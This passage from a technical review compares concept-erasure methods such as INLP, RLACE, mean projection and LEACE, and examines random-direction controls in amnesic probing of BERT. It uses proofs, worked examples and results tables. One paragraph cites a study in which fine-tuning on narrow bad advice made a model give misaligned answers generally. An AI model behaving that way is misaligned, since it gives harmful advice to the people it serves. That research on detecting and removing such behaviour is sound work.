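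Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, is the most thorough of these erasers. It minimises a measure of how strongly smooth functions of the representation correlate with functions of the property. With a suitable kernel, this measure is zero only if the representation and the property are independent.

In each round, a neural network first transforms the representations to reduce their dependence on the property while preserving their dependence on the original representations. The method then selects features that are strongly related to the original representations but have no covariance with the property, and passes them to the next round.

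Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator by using it to remove the author's race from two sets of tweets and gender from the biographies. They trained several nonlinear classifiers on the result and counted only the most accurate. Obliviator brought that classifier's accuracy close to the majority rate on all three datasets. The best of the earlier methods they tried left it 8 to 12 points above that rate with unmodified BERT, and 12 to 14 points above with a BERT trained further on the task. They did not include gradient-based projection in the comparison.

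Obliviator preserved sentiment and profession better when it was given the labels for these tasks. That option makes little sense in amnesic probing, where the task is word prediction, because an experimenter who set the eraser to protect word prediction could no longer use its accuracy as the test.

Obliviator would also be hard to use in amnesic probing. It produces a new set of features instead of an edited version of BERT's 768 numbers, so BERT's original output layer wouldn't work on them. An experimenter would have to train a new output layer, and would then be studying a different model.

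### The cost of removing every trace

Even a perfect nonlinear eraser couldn't remove a property completely and keep everything else that depends on it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the exact limit. After perfect erasure, the edited representation can contain at most H(X|A) bits of information about the original representation X, where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the property A is known. If it contains more, some of the property must leak, and the smallest possible leak grows in proportion to the information kept.

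Suppose a language has four equally common words, "the", "a", "cat" and "dog". Identifying a word takes two bits, and its part of speech accounts for one of them, so perfectly erasing part of speech leaves at most one bit of information about the word. An eraser could reach this limit by giving "the" and "cat" one representation, and "a" and "dog" another. The part of speech can't be recovered from either representation, but the best guess at the word is right only half the time.

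That loss occurs however the model works. The accuracy of a model that looked up each visible word in a list, with no notion of nouns or determiners, would also fall from 100 to 50 percent. Likewise, if an eraser removed every trace of coarse part of speech from BERT, its accuracy on visible words would have to fall from 94 percent to about 32 percent or less, with some leeway for words that belong to several categories. A fall of that size would not show whether BERT uses part of speech.

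So for part of speech, amnesic probing needs an erasure method that leaves some traces. The experiment can test whether BERT depends on part-of-speech information in the form that a linear probe can extract, which is a narrower claim than that BERT uses part of speech at all.

Phrase boundaries are a better case for a nonlinear eraser than part of speech. Many words can occur either at the start of a phrase or inside one, so knowing the word doesn't tell you whether it starts a phrase, though it usually tells you its part of speech. Perfectly removing a yes-or-no property also need not remove more than one bit of information. If an eraser perfectly removed phrase starts from BERT's last layer and BERT still predicted words just as well, leftover traces could no longer explain the lack of damage.

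## How RLACE, mean projection and LEACE remove less

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues accept both complaints about INLP but still think amnesic probing is a sound test. They kept all four steps of the test and replaced only the eraser. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had already recommended that future probing studies consider mean projection instead of INLP.

RLACE, mean projection and LEACE are meant to hide the property from every linear classifier while otherwise changing the representations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a phrase starts at a word, deleting one direction is enough, whereas INLP deleted 36 in the 2021 experiments.

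### RLACE

INLP trains the best classifier it can and deletes that classifier's direction, even if the deletion leaves the next classifier almost as accurate. RLACE, short for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, instead chooses the deletion by how badly the next classifier will do. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues describe it as a game between a classifier and a projection:

min over **θ**, max over **P**, of Σₙ ℓ(*y*ₙ, **θ** · **Px**ₙ)

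Here **x**ₙ is the *n*th representation, *y*ₙ is its label, **θ** holds the classifier's weights, and ℓ is the loss. Training adjusts **θ** to lower the total loss and **P** to raise it. **P** must be an orthogonal projection that removes *k* directions, where the experimenter chooses *k* in advance. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues recommend the smallest *k* that maximizes the loss.

For linear regression, "Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" gives an exact solution, deleting the covariance between the representations and the property. For classification, it has to search by gradient steps, which is difficult because a point between two projections may not be a projection. For example, the average of the projections onto the horizontal and vertical axes halves every vector. Applying it twice leaves a quarter of the vector, but applying a projection twice has the same effect as applying it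 once, so the average isn't a projection. A search that moves in small steps would therefore keep leaving the set of projections.

Their answer was to allow all averages of projections as well. This larger set, the Fantope, contains the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its own axes) lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the rank of a permitted projection. The search then repeats three steps:

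1. Keep **P** fixed and change **θ** slightly to lower the loss.
2. Keep **θ** fixed and change **P** slightly to raise the loss.
3. Replace **P** with the nearest matrix in the Fantope.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues say that this relaxation makes the game convex–concave, a type that is usually easy to solve. That seems too optimistic, because for a fixed **θ** the logistic loss is convex in **P**, and maximising over **P** would be easy only if the loss were concave. The search is therefore not guaranteed to find the best projection. It still worked well in their experiments, and on GloVe the final matrix was close to a true projection.

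With *k* = 1, RLACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender in GloVe from 100 percent to almost 50. On the biographies, it gave these results (accuracies in percent, with a majority rate of 53.52 for gender):

| Eraser | Directions deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.32 | 79.14 | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 98.98 | 79.09 | 0.137 |
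| RLACE | 1 | 52.48 | 78.86 | 0.109 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.21 | 71.94 | 0.099 |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.77 | 77.28 | 0.102 |

Deleting 100 directions lowered profession accuracy by 7.2 points with INLP but only 1.9 with RLACE, so the number of directions can't fully explain INLP's side effects. Presumably RLACE could not improve its objective after the first direction, so the other 99 were more or less arbitrary. INLP always deletes a direction that a classifier used, and such directions may well matter for professions too. The damage also depends on the network, since deleting 100 INLP directions from a BERT trained further on the profession task lowered accuracy by only 0.14 points.

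Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues also ran RLACE on the raw pixels of small grey photographs of faces, where the effect of a deletion is visible. Deleting one direction was enough to hide whether a person wore glasses, but it put a faint imitation of sunglasses on every face. So an eraser makes the two groups alike, but the results don't necessarily look like natural faces without glasses. Similarly, after an erasure, BERT's output layer may receive representations that no real word would produce.

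### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah and colleagues get rid of the search altogether. For a property with two classes, mean projection works as follows:

1. Average the representations in each class.
2. Subtract one average from the other.
3. Project every representation along the resulting direction.

Both averages then fall on the same point. With more than two classes, an experimenter can get one direction per class by subtracting the average of everything else from that class's average. Twelve part-of-speech tags give twelve directions, but at most eleven are independent, because the overall average is a weighted average of the class averages. Haghighatkhah and colleagues get the same subspace from fewer vectors. For male, female and neutral words, they use two vectors, neutral minus female and neutral minus male.

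These limits are far below what INLP deleted from BERT when the word was visible:

| Property | Classes | Most directions mean projection can delete | Directions INLP deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 41 | 40 | 738 |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 44 | 585 |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 11 | 264 |
| Phrase start | 2 | 1 | 36 |

The directions are usually not at right angles to each other, so deleting them one after another can leave part of them behind. The experimenter has to delete their whole span at once, or recompute the averages after each deletion.

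A few extreme points can move an average a long way. Suppose all ten items in class A are at 0, while class B has nine items at 1 and one at −9. Both averages are 0, so mean projection removes nothing. Yet a classifier that assigns everything above 0.5 to B gets 19 of the 20 items right.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore also propose a version that uses Tukey medians, which extend the ordinary median to many dimensions. In the example, the medians are 0 and 1, so this version would delete the direction. They prove that it forces a linear classifier to make at least a certain number of mistakes, and that no single projection can guarantee many more. But Tukey medians take too long to compute in hundreds of dimensions, and mean projection worked well enough in practice that they recommend it instead.

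### Why equal means are enough

The example with the outlier shows that equal class means don't limit a classifier's accuracy, but they do limit its loss. *LEACE* proves that all classes have the same mean if and only if no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on any convex loss.

Equal class means are sufficient because, with a convex loss, no linear predictor can then do better than the best constant guess. Convexity means that the loss at the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses, so replacing each prediction with the average for its class can't increase the loss. Because the predictor is linear, that average is its prediction for the class mean. If all the classes have the same mean, every item now gets the same prediction, with no increase in loss.

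For the other direction of the proof, suppose that a constant guess is the best possible for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The best constant guess gives each class *i* a probability equal to its frequency *p*ᵢ. Write *z*ᵢ for a number that is 1 if an item belongs to class *i* and 0 otherwise, **μ**ᵢ for the mean of class *i*, and **μ** for the overall mean. Starting from zero weights, the rate at which the loss changes with the weights for class *i* is

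E[(*p*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)**x**] = *p*ᵢ(**μ** − **μ**ᵢ)

If a class mean **μ**ᵢ differed from the overall mean **μ**, a small change in the weights would lower the loss below that of the constant guess. So if the constant guess is the best, every class mean must equal the overall mean.

The covariance between the representation and *z*ᵢ is E[*z*ᵢ**x**] − *p*ᵢ**μ**, which equals *p*ᵢ(**μ**ᵢ − **μ**). This is zero exactly when **μ**ᵢ = **μ**, so equal means and zero covariance are the same condition. This condition is stricter than Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell's, which allows the best linear classifier to have a slightly lower cross-entropy than a constant guess.

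The covariance makes it easy to check whether an eraser achieves linear guardedness. Suppose the columns of a matrix **C** are the covariances between the representations and each label. An eraser that multiplies each representation by a matrix **A** and adds a constant vector changes **C** to **AC**, so it achieves linear guardedness if and only if **AC** = **0**.

With two classes, both columns lie along the difference between the means, so deleting one direction is enough for any yes-or-no property in any set of vectors. The theorem therefore guarantees the single gender direction in GloVe that Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues had presented as an experimental finding, in contrast to an earlier hypothesis that gender needs many. The existence of that direction is not evidence of how GloVe represents gender. With two classes, mean projection is also the only orthogonal projection that deletes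 one direction and makes the means equal, so a perfect RLACE search with *k* = 1 would find it.

In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which applies a singular value decomposition to the covariance matrix **C**. This ranks directions by how strongly they covary with the labels, and SAL deletes the top few. If SAL deletes every direction with a nonzero covariance, it achieves linear guardedness, and for two classes it is the same as mean projection.

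When Shao and colleagues used SAL to remove gender from GloVe embeddings, deleting the first direction had no effect, and deleting the second reduced linear accuracy to 50.2 percent. One direction should have been enough, but they probably did not subtract the overall mean first, in which case the first direction would mostly reflect what all the words had in common.

Shao and colleagues also found that, with SAL and other methods, a classifier can do badly on projected vectors unless it is retrained. This is a serious problem for amnesic probing, because the main test does not retrain BERT's output layer. The eraser should therefore produce representations that the original output layer can still use.

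### LEACE

Mean projection and SAL move each representation at right angles to the subspace where it will end up. The theorem doesn't require this. It says which directions have to vanish, but leaves open where the points should land. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses that freedom to find the edit with the smallest mean squared change:

r(**x**) = **x** − **W**⁺**PW**(**x** − E[**x**])

E[**x**] is the mean representation. **W** is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the representation's covariance matrix **Σ**. Multiplying by **W** removes correlations between the dimensions and gives each one a variance of 1. **W**⁺ reverses this, and **P** is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace spanned by the columns of **WC**.

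In the two-feature example, the classes A and B are centred on (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each class, both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Over both classes, *x*₁ has variance 2, because the distance between the centres adds 1, so **Σ** has rows (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). With A counted as 1 and B as −1, **C** is (1, 0). The whitening matrix has rows (0.80, −0.30) and (−0.30, 1.18).

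LEACE handles the point (2, 1) like this:

1. **Whiten.** Multiplying by **W** gives (1.31, 0.58).
2. **Project.** After whitening, the means differ along (0.80, −0.30). The part of the point that lies along this direction is (0.97, −0.36).
3. **Unwhiten.** Multiplying by **W**⁺ turns this part into (1.2, 0).
4. **Subtract.** The edited point is (2, 1) − (1.2, 0) = (0.8, 1).

For any other point, the same steps subtract (*x*₁ − 0.8*x*₂, 0) and leave (0.8*x*₂, *x*₂). INLP's first round deletes the direction of the best classifier, whose score is also *x*₁ − 0.8*x*₂. INLP and LEACE both bring this score to zero, which puts every point on the line through the origin and (0.8, 1). INLP moves the points along the classifier's weights, which leaves the two centres apart, while LEACE moves them along the difference between the means, so the centres coincide.

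To compare the sizes of the edits, we need three averages: *x*₁² averages 2, *x*₂² averages 1, and *x*₁*x*₂ averages 0.8. Mean projection deletes the direction (1, 0) and sends each point to (0, *x*₂), so its mean squared change is the average of *x*₁², which is 2. For LEACE, the change is the average of (*x*₁ − 0.8*x*₂)², or

2 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 1 = 1.36

INLP's two rounds move every point to the origin, a change of 2 + 1 = 3. The first round alone changes the points by only 1.36/1.64 = 0.83, but afterward a classifier can still be right 68 percent of the time.

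| Eraser | Where (*x*₁, *x*₂) ends up | Mean squared change | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | Nearest point on the line through (0.8, 1) | 0.83 | 68% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | 50% |
| Mean projection | (0, *x*₂) | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | (0.8*x*₂, *x*₂) | 1.36 | 50% |

LEACE moves the points less on average than mean projection does, because it projects onto a tilted line that follows the cloud of points more closely. Mean projection is orthogonal, so it moves each point to the nearest place on its own target, the vertical line where *x*₁ is zero. LEACE is an oblique projection, which means it moves points at a slant to its target line. Both methods delete *x*₁, but LEACE then replaces it with 0.8*x*₂, the best linear guess at *x*₁ from *x*₂. The guess contains no information about the class, because *x*₂ contains none.

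*LEACE* proves that the same formula also minimises every weighted version of the mean squared change. This matters for amnesic probing because Elazar and colleagues treat each vocabulary word's score at BERT's last layer as a weighted sum of the representation's numbers. When one word's weights define the distance, no other affine eraser achieves linear guardedness with a smaller mean squared change in that word's score. The same LEACE eraser has this property for all 30,000 words.

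Subtracting E[**x**] helps too. INLP and the basic form of mean projection project towards the origin, so they also delete part of the vector that all words share, which carries no information about part of speech. If every *x*₁ in the example were 10 higher, mean projection would shift the points by about 10 and cause a mean squared change of 102, while LEACE's change would still be 1.36. The output layer could easily correct such a shift if it were retrained, but not if it is frozen.

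If the experimenter knows every item's true label, oracle LEACE can make an even smaller edit. It subtracts from each representation the difference between its class mean and the overall mean. In the example, it moves every A one unit left and every B one unit right, a mean squared change of 1. The two clouds have the same shape here, so they then coincide, and no classifier can tell them apart. Experimenters in amnesic probing have the labels, but an edit that depends on the label is a different experiment from applying one fixed projection to every word, because two words with the same representation but different labels would end up in different places.

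### The test on biographies

*LEACE* compares the three erasers on BERT's representations of the biographies: INLP and RLACE with up to 100 directions deleted, and LEACE with one. It plots how well a new linear classifier could predict gender against the mean squared size of the edit. Only LEACE brought gender accuracy down to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also around a hundred times faster than RLACE because it doesn't need to search.

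With the profession classifier apparently left unchanged, LEACE reduced accuracy at predicting professions from 79.3 to 77.3 percent and the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1 percent, but it also raised the gap to 0.158, undoing most of the reduction. This fits the finding of He and colleagues that an eraser can equalise two groups overall while leaving differences within subgroups. The gap compares men and women within the same profession, but LEACE only equalises the averages over all professions.

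These numbers don't show that LEACE preserves professions better than RLACE, which lost only 0.28 points in the earlier test. There is also reason to expect no difference after the classifier is retrained. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that two projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions after retraining, even if they move the points to different places. The proof assumes that the loss has a unique minimum and that training doesn't penalise large weights.

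In the two-feature example, mean projection leaves (0, *x*₂) and LEACE leaves (0.8*x*₂, *x*₂). In either case, a retrained classifier can use only *x*₂ and just has to adjust the weight it gives it. But a frozen classifier that computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ gives a score of *x*₂ after mean projection and 1.8*x*₂ after LEACE, so the choice of eraser affects its predictions. LEACE's smaller edit is therefore an advantage mainly when the final layer stays frozen, as it does in the main amnesic test.

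A smaller edit doesn't guarantee better performance on a task. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) compared several erasers at settings that allowed a linear probe less than 10 percent leakage. They measured task accuracy in the group where it was lowest, with each group being one combination of the task label and the erased property. On the biographies, this accuracy was 78.77 percent before erasure, 59.47 after INLP, 59.47 after LEACE and 59.53 after RLACE. On a set of bird photographs, it was 27.88 percent after INLP and 13.71 after LEACE. INLP had 6.88 percent leakage there, so some of its lead may come from having erased less.

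### What LEACE does not promise

LEACE guarantees only that, on the data used to fit it, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. It can leave nonlinear traces, which a later layer of BERT might use. The paper *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method could prevent every nonlinear classifier from detecting a property without destroying other information, unless the experimenter knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the representation could contain the property in encrypted form, and the method would have to break the encryption before it could erase the property.

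Like any eraser that achieves linear guardedness, LEACE must also change real correlates of the property. If nouns are rarer than other words on average, LEACE must change any feature that tracks word frequency until its average is the same for nouns and other words. A model that uses only frequency could then make worse predictions, even though it never used part of speech.

LEACE also has a practical drawback. Its oblique projection can make a vector longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the example, LEACE sends (0, 1) to (0.8, 1), which is 28 percent longer. *LEACE* reports that when the method was first applied at every layer of larger language models, the representations in some models grew until the computation failed. The method now checks whether the edit would increase the total variance, and if so, it mixes LEACE's matrix with SAL's in the proportion that keeps the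 variance constant. Both matrices send the columns of **C** to zero, so any mixture of them does too, and the guarantee still holds.

### SPLINCE and the choice of what to protect

LEACE keeps its edit small but knows nothing about the task. If the task label covaries with the property, the edit may remove much of what the model needs. SPLINCE, the method that Holstege and colleagues propose, adds a second requirement. Write **D** for the covariance between the representation and a task label. SPLINCE looks for the matrix **A** with the smallest mean squared change such that

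**AC** = 0 and **AD** = **D**

The first condition hides the property from linear predictors, as in LEACE, and the second keeps the covariance with the task unchanged. SPLINCE whitens, projects and unwhitens like LEACE, but it projects the points onto a different subspace.

Suppose the task label in the two-feature example covaries equally with both numbers, so that **D** points along (1, 1). SPLINCE must delete (1, 0) and preserve (1, 1), so it sends (*x*₁, *x*₂) to (*x*₂, *x*₂). The mean squared change is 2 − 1.6 + 1 = 1.4, slightly more than LEACE's 1.36. But if **D** points along (1, 0.2), SPLINCE sends each point to (5*x*₂, *x*₂), and the change rises to 2 − 8 + 25 = 19. The closer the task's direction is to the property's, the more SPLINCE stretches what remains. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method can distort representations and sometimes fails in a network's middle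 layers.

They tested it on the last layer of three Llama models, with sentences about professions. Each profession has a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The aim was to remove the stereotype and keep the factual gender. In the unedited models, a one-unit increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6 to 4.0. After SAL, LEACE or SPLINCE, this factor was between 0.79 and 0.88, so the stereotype's original effect had gone. The factor for the factual score differed much more between the erasers:

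| Model | Unedited | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

LEACE preserved more of the factual effect than SAL in all three models, as expected with a frozen output layer. SPLINCE preserved even more, and Holstege and colleagues argue that it may be more precise for causal experiments. For example, it could remove gender bias while leaving grammatical gender intact.

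The Llama 2 results give a reason to doubt this, because preserving a covariance evidently does not preserve the model's behaviour. Both models responded over 50% more strongly to factual gender after SPLINCE than before any edit. That might be welcome to someone who wants a less biased model, but in a causal test it is a side effect, because the edit should change only the property being tested.

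When amnesic probing removes part of speech, the obvious task label is the word BERT has to predict, but SPLINCE can't protect it. Suppose each word has only one part of speech. The covariance with "determiner" is then the sum of the covariances with "the", "a" and all the other determiners. An eraser that preserves the covariance with each of these words also preserves their sum, so it can't remove the covariance with "determiner". This conflict is avoided only to the extent that words like "line" have more than one part of speech.

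An experimenter could protect something narrower instead, such as whether a word belongs to a name. This would answer the objection that erasing part of speech also damages information about names. But the result would depend on which correlates the experimenter chose to protect, and Holstege and colleagues say they have no theory of when preserving the covariance with a task is best.

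## Whether random directions and restored labels are fair controls

The causal interpretation of amnesic probing depends on INLP doing more harm than random deletion, and on restoring the true labels repairing most of that harm. The random control deletes the same number of directions as INLP, calculated as the number of labels times the number of rounds. But INLP's directions may not all be independent, and they may contain much more of the representation than random ones.

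As Elazar and colleagues themselves say, even a fair random control could show only that INLP deleted directions that matter for predicting words. Those directions may have nothing to do with part of speech.

### More directions than BERT has

Any 768 random vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so together they span BERT's whole space. INLP's classifiers can overlap, so INLP may delete fewer directions than its nominal count. For phrase starts, the nominal count of 36 is 18 rounds times two labels. But with two labels, each round deletes only one direction, so INLP presumably deleted only 18 directions while the control deleted 36.

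When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the experiments, they also measured the rank of the representations before and after INLP. Word accuracies are in percent:

| Word and property | Directions counted | Fall in measured rank | Words right after INLP | After as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, dependency label | 779 | 629 | 8.74 | 4.67 |
| Visible, fine part of speech | 765 | 617 | 14.60 | 4.86 |
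| Visible, coarse part of speech | 240 | 198 | 72.95 | 90.21 |
| Hidden, dependency label | 738 | 425 | 16.96 | 9.24 |
| Hidden, fine part of speech | 900 | 440 | 13.94 | 4.67 |
| Hidden, coarse part of speech | 240 | 210 | 33.29 | 54.29 |

Removing more than 768 random directions always gives an accuracy of 4.67 percent here, as it did in 2021, when removing 820 directions set every representation to zero. The accuracy is the same for visible and hidden words, which is consistent with the model making the same guess every time. Removing 765 random directions leaves three dimensions, and accuracy is barely higher, at 4.86 percent.

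In four of the six rows, random deletion does more damage than INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues take this to mean that INLP can't establish a causal link for dependency labels or fine part of speech. But in those rows the control also deleted many more independent directions. For fine part of speech with the word hidden, INLP left a rank of 320 and the control left a rank of zero.

The 2021 paper used the same corpus and included random deletions of other sizes, which allow a rough comparison at equal rank. With hidden words, accuracy was 24.69 percent after deleting 675 random directions, but only 16.96 and 13.94 percent after INLP deleted far fewer independent directions. With visible words, deleting 738 random directions left 12.31 percent accuracy, compared with 8.74 percent after INLP for dependency labels. For fine part of speech, deleting 585 random directions left 56.47 percent,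 while INLP deleted slightly more and left 14.60 percent. The comparison mixes runs from two papers, but it suggests that a control matched on rank would have reversed the result in all four rows. So the finding that random removal hurts accuracy more than INLP is probably due, at least in part, to the number of directions deleted.

The rank figures are noisy. For coarse part of speech with the word visible, mean projection appears to have raised the rank by 17. A projection cannot add independent directions, so it is more likely that the software undercounted the rank before the edit. The unedited representations had a measured rank of 739 with the word visible and 760 with it hidden. After mean projection, the ranks for the three properties were 727, 723 and 756 in both settings, each exactly 768 minus the property's number of labels. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest instead that the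 projection may have removed some noise.

The unedited representations therefore probably span all or nearly all of the 768 dimensions. Software that computes rank usually ignores directions that are tiny compared with the largest one. Mean projection may shrink the largest direction by deleting part of the vector that all words share, so that the small directions are counted again. If so, INLP may have deleted up to 29 more directions than the table shows for visible words and up to 8 more for hidden words. These extra directions are too few to change the comparison with random deletion.

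### Equal numbers, unequal amounts

When few directions are removed, the random control has the opposite weakness, because it removes very little variance. Suppose a cloud of points has a variance of 9 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical, or 10 in total. Deleting a direction at an angle θ to the horizontal removes 9cos²θ + sin²θ. This averages 5 over all angles, or half the total, while deleting the horizontal direction removes 9.

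Deleting *k* random directions out of *d* removes *k*/*d* of the variance on average, however the data are distributed. The projection onto the deleted directions, averaged over all random choices, is the same in every direction, so it is a multiple of the identity matrix. Its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) is *k*, so the multiple is *k*/*d*. For BERT, deleting 240 random directions removes 31 percent of the variance, but deleting 12 removes only 1.6 percent.

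Learned directions usually account for more variance than random ones. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports that a direction fitted to human annotations accounted for between 1.63 and 4.82 percent of the variance in five sets of representations. Random directions accounted for between 0.049 and 0.259 percent on average, and none of the 500 sampled accounted for as much as the learned one.

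The control also gets weaker as models get wider. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares deleting a concept's direction with deleting a random one for 472 pairs of a concept and a model. Deleting the concept's direction reduced the separation between examples by 66.3 percent on average, 2,552 times the median for a random direction. But as the paper notes, a random direction's expected squared overlap with any fixed direction is 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions, so this baseline reflects the model's width, not the concept. In a model twice as wide, the same 66.3 percent would give a ratio about twice as large.

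The same caution applies to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), which studies why training a model on narrow bad advice can make it behave badly in general. Deleting a learned subspace throughout training reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while deleting a random subspace of the same rank changed nothing. The model's representations have 5,120 dimensions, and the extracted subspaces have ranks of four to eight. A random subspace that small would hold less than 0.2 percent of the variance on average, so deleting it would be unlikely to change anything.

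*LEACE* applies its random control at every layer of several language models, deleting fewer than 20 directions per layer to match the rank of the part-of-speech information. In LLaMA 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the loss stayed at 0.69 bits per byte. In the much narrower Pythia 160M, it rose from 0.90 to 0.99. In its rerun of the BERT experiments, *LEACE* uses a random deletion of rank 18 as the baseline. This is close to the 17 directions that LEACE removed, but INLP removed 360, so the rerun has no matched control for INLP.

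One way to correct for this is to match the size of the edit, using the cosine similarity between the original and edited representations. Since deleting *k* random directions leaves a cosine of about √(1 − *k*/768), an orthogonal projection with cosine *c* is about as large an edit as deleting 768(1 − *c*²) random directions. Applied to Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' cosines, this gives the following equivalents:

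| Word and property | INLP: counted | INLP: random equivalent | Mean projection: counted | Mean projection: random equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, dependency label | 779 | 694 | 41 | 239 |
| Visible, fine part of speech | 765 | 663 | 45 | 276 |
| Visible, coarse part of speech | 240 | 276 | 12 | 132 |
| Hidden, dependency label | 738 | 576 | 41 | 264 |
| Hidden, fine part of speech | 900 | 598 | 45 | 301 |
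| Hidden, coarse part of speech | 240 | 336 | 12 | 173 |

By this measure, the control was too strong for INLP on dependency labels and fine part of speech, and about right for coarse part of speech with the word visible. It was much too weak for mean projection, because it deleted only 41 random directions, and matching the size of mean projection's edit would have taken about 240.

Matching the size weakens the evidence from mean projection but doesn't remove it. BERT got 79.49 percent of visible words right after mean projection of dependency labels, compared with 93.98 percent after the official control and 90.21 percent after deleting 240 random directions. Using the random deletion as the control therefore narrows the gap from 14 points to 11. The cosine is only a rough guide, because it is also affected by changes to the vector that all words share.

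### Baselines that match more than a number

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tried a dropout baseline, which sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero instead of deleting random directions. They left it out of their tables because it gave the same results. This agreement is not an independent check, because a random coordinate is also a direction chosen without regard to the property, and *k* random coordinates hold *k*/*d* of the variance on average, as *k* random directions do.

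Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, matched the variance instead. Small networks learned simple tasks, such as tracking whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd number of ones. For each network and task, Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction. In the cells Jiang reports in detail, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 19 to 69 percent, while deleting the matched directions lowered it by at most 0.0034 percent. The match may have been loose, because most of the probe directions had tens of times the variance of a typical random direction, and Jiang accepted candidates further from the target whenever fewer than 200 fell within 20 percent of it.

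Jiang also compared INLP with deleting random subspaces of equal dimension. On a task that required counting open brackets, INLP reached its limit of 100 of the 128 directions. For one network, deleting those directions removed 93 percent of the accuracy above chance, while deleting 100 random directions removed 59 percent. At 32 directions, the losses were 83 and 4 percent. Jiang therefore recommends comparing cells at the same number of directions, low enough that random deletion does little harm. Elazar and colleagues' curves of accuracy after each round allow a similar comparison and show a gap well before INLP stops.

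A tougher baseline deletes the directions of highest variance, found without labels. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) used it in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of how language models represent the language of a text. They gave the models maths problems in eleven languages and trained a probe to recognise the language. They then deleted ten directions that separated the languages' average representations and tested the probe again without retraining it, much as amnesic probing leaves BERT's output layer frozen. In three of four models, the probe's accuracy fell to between 24.3 and 35.7 percent.

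The probe was still right every time after the deletion of ten random directions, but deleting ten high-variance directions also reduced its accuracy substantially in those three models. The random control alone therefore can't show that the edit hit something specific to language. Punglia and colleagues conclude that disrupting a frozen classifier doesn't distinguish the language directions from directions fitted without labels. A BERT output layer could be just as sensitive to the loss of high-variance directions, and neither the 2021 study nor the rerun tested this.

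The high-variance control can also be too strict. If part of speech accounts for much of the variation between BERT's representations, the top directions will encode it, and deleting them will hurt BERT's predictions for the same reason the experiment is meant to detect. An experimenter who uses this control should therefore also check how well a new probe can find the property after the deletion.

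Other researchers randomise the direction while preserving the shape of the data. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) argues that uniformly random directions are a poor baseline because real representations vary much more in some directions than others. One of its alternatives is the difference between two randomly chosen real representations. *SteerCheck* (2026), which audits attempts to change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its representations, uses a version with paired examples, randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. This preserves the data and the estimation method but breaks the link with the labels.

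For amnesic probing, the simplest equivalent would be to shuffle the part-of-speech tags among the tokens and run the same eraser. With mean projection, the class averages would differ only by chance, and chance differences are larger along directions of high variance. In the cloud with variances of 9 and 1, a direction found from shuffled tags removes a variance of 7 on average, compared with 5 for a uniformly random direction. INLP would need a fixed number of rounds, because its stopping rule would otherwise end the run immediately.

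A probe can't predict shuffled tags by recognising words, so they also avoid Elazar and colleagues' objection to Hewitt and Liang's random tags. *SteerCheck* warns, however, that a direction with randomised signs can still overlap with the real one, so the control may still produce some of the effect.

Random directions may also do too much damage for their size. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) points out that a uniformly random direction is almost at right angles to the region where a model's representations lie. Adding it could disrupt predictions just because the result is a vector the model doesn't normally encounter. The paper therefore also adds directions from a learned dictionary of the model's features, scaled to the same length. Deleting directions differs from adding a vector, but a large random deletion also gives BERT's output layer inputs unlike any it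 saw in training.

Finally, a single random draw may be unrepresentative, especially when it contains only a few directions. *LEACE* samples a new random subspace for each batch of text and reports the average loss. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) repeats its comparison with five random vectors and reports a small spread. Jiang used 500 random directions for single-direction deletions, which allows a significance test. If none does as much damage as the probe's direction, the *p*-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report results from a single run, although they got similar results when they repeated some of the experiments.

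### What the labels add

The gold-label control is supposed to restore only the information that erasure removed. But in the 2021 results for coarse part of speech, it raised accuracy above the original level, by three points for visible words and almost ten for hidden ones. The increase could come from either adding the true labels or retraining the output layer.

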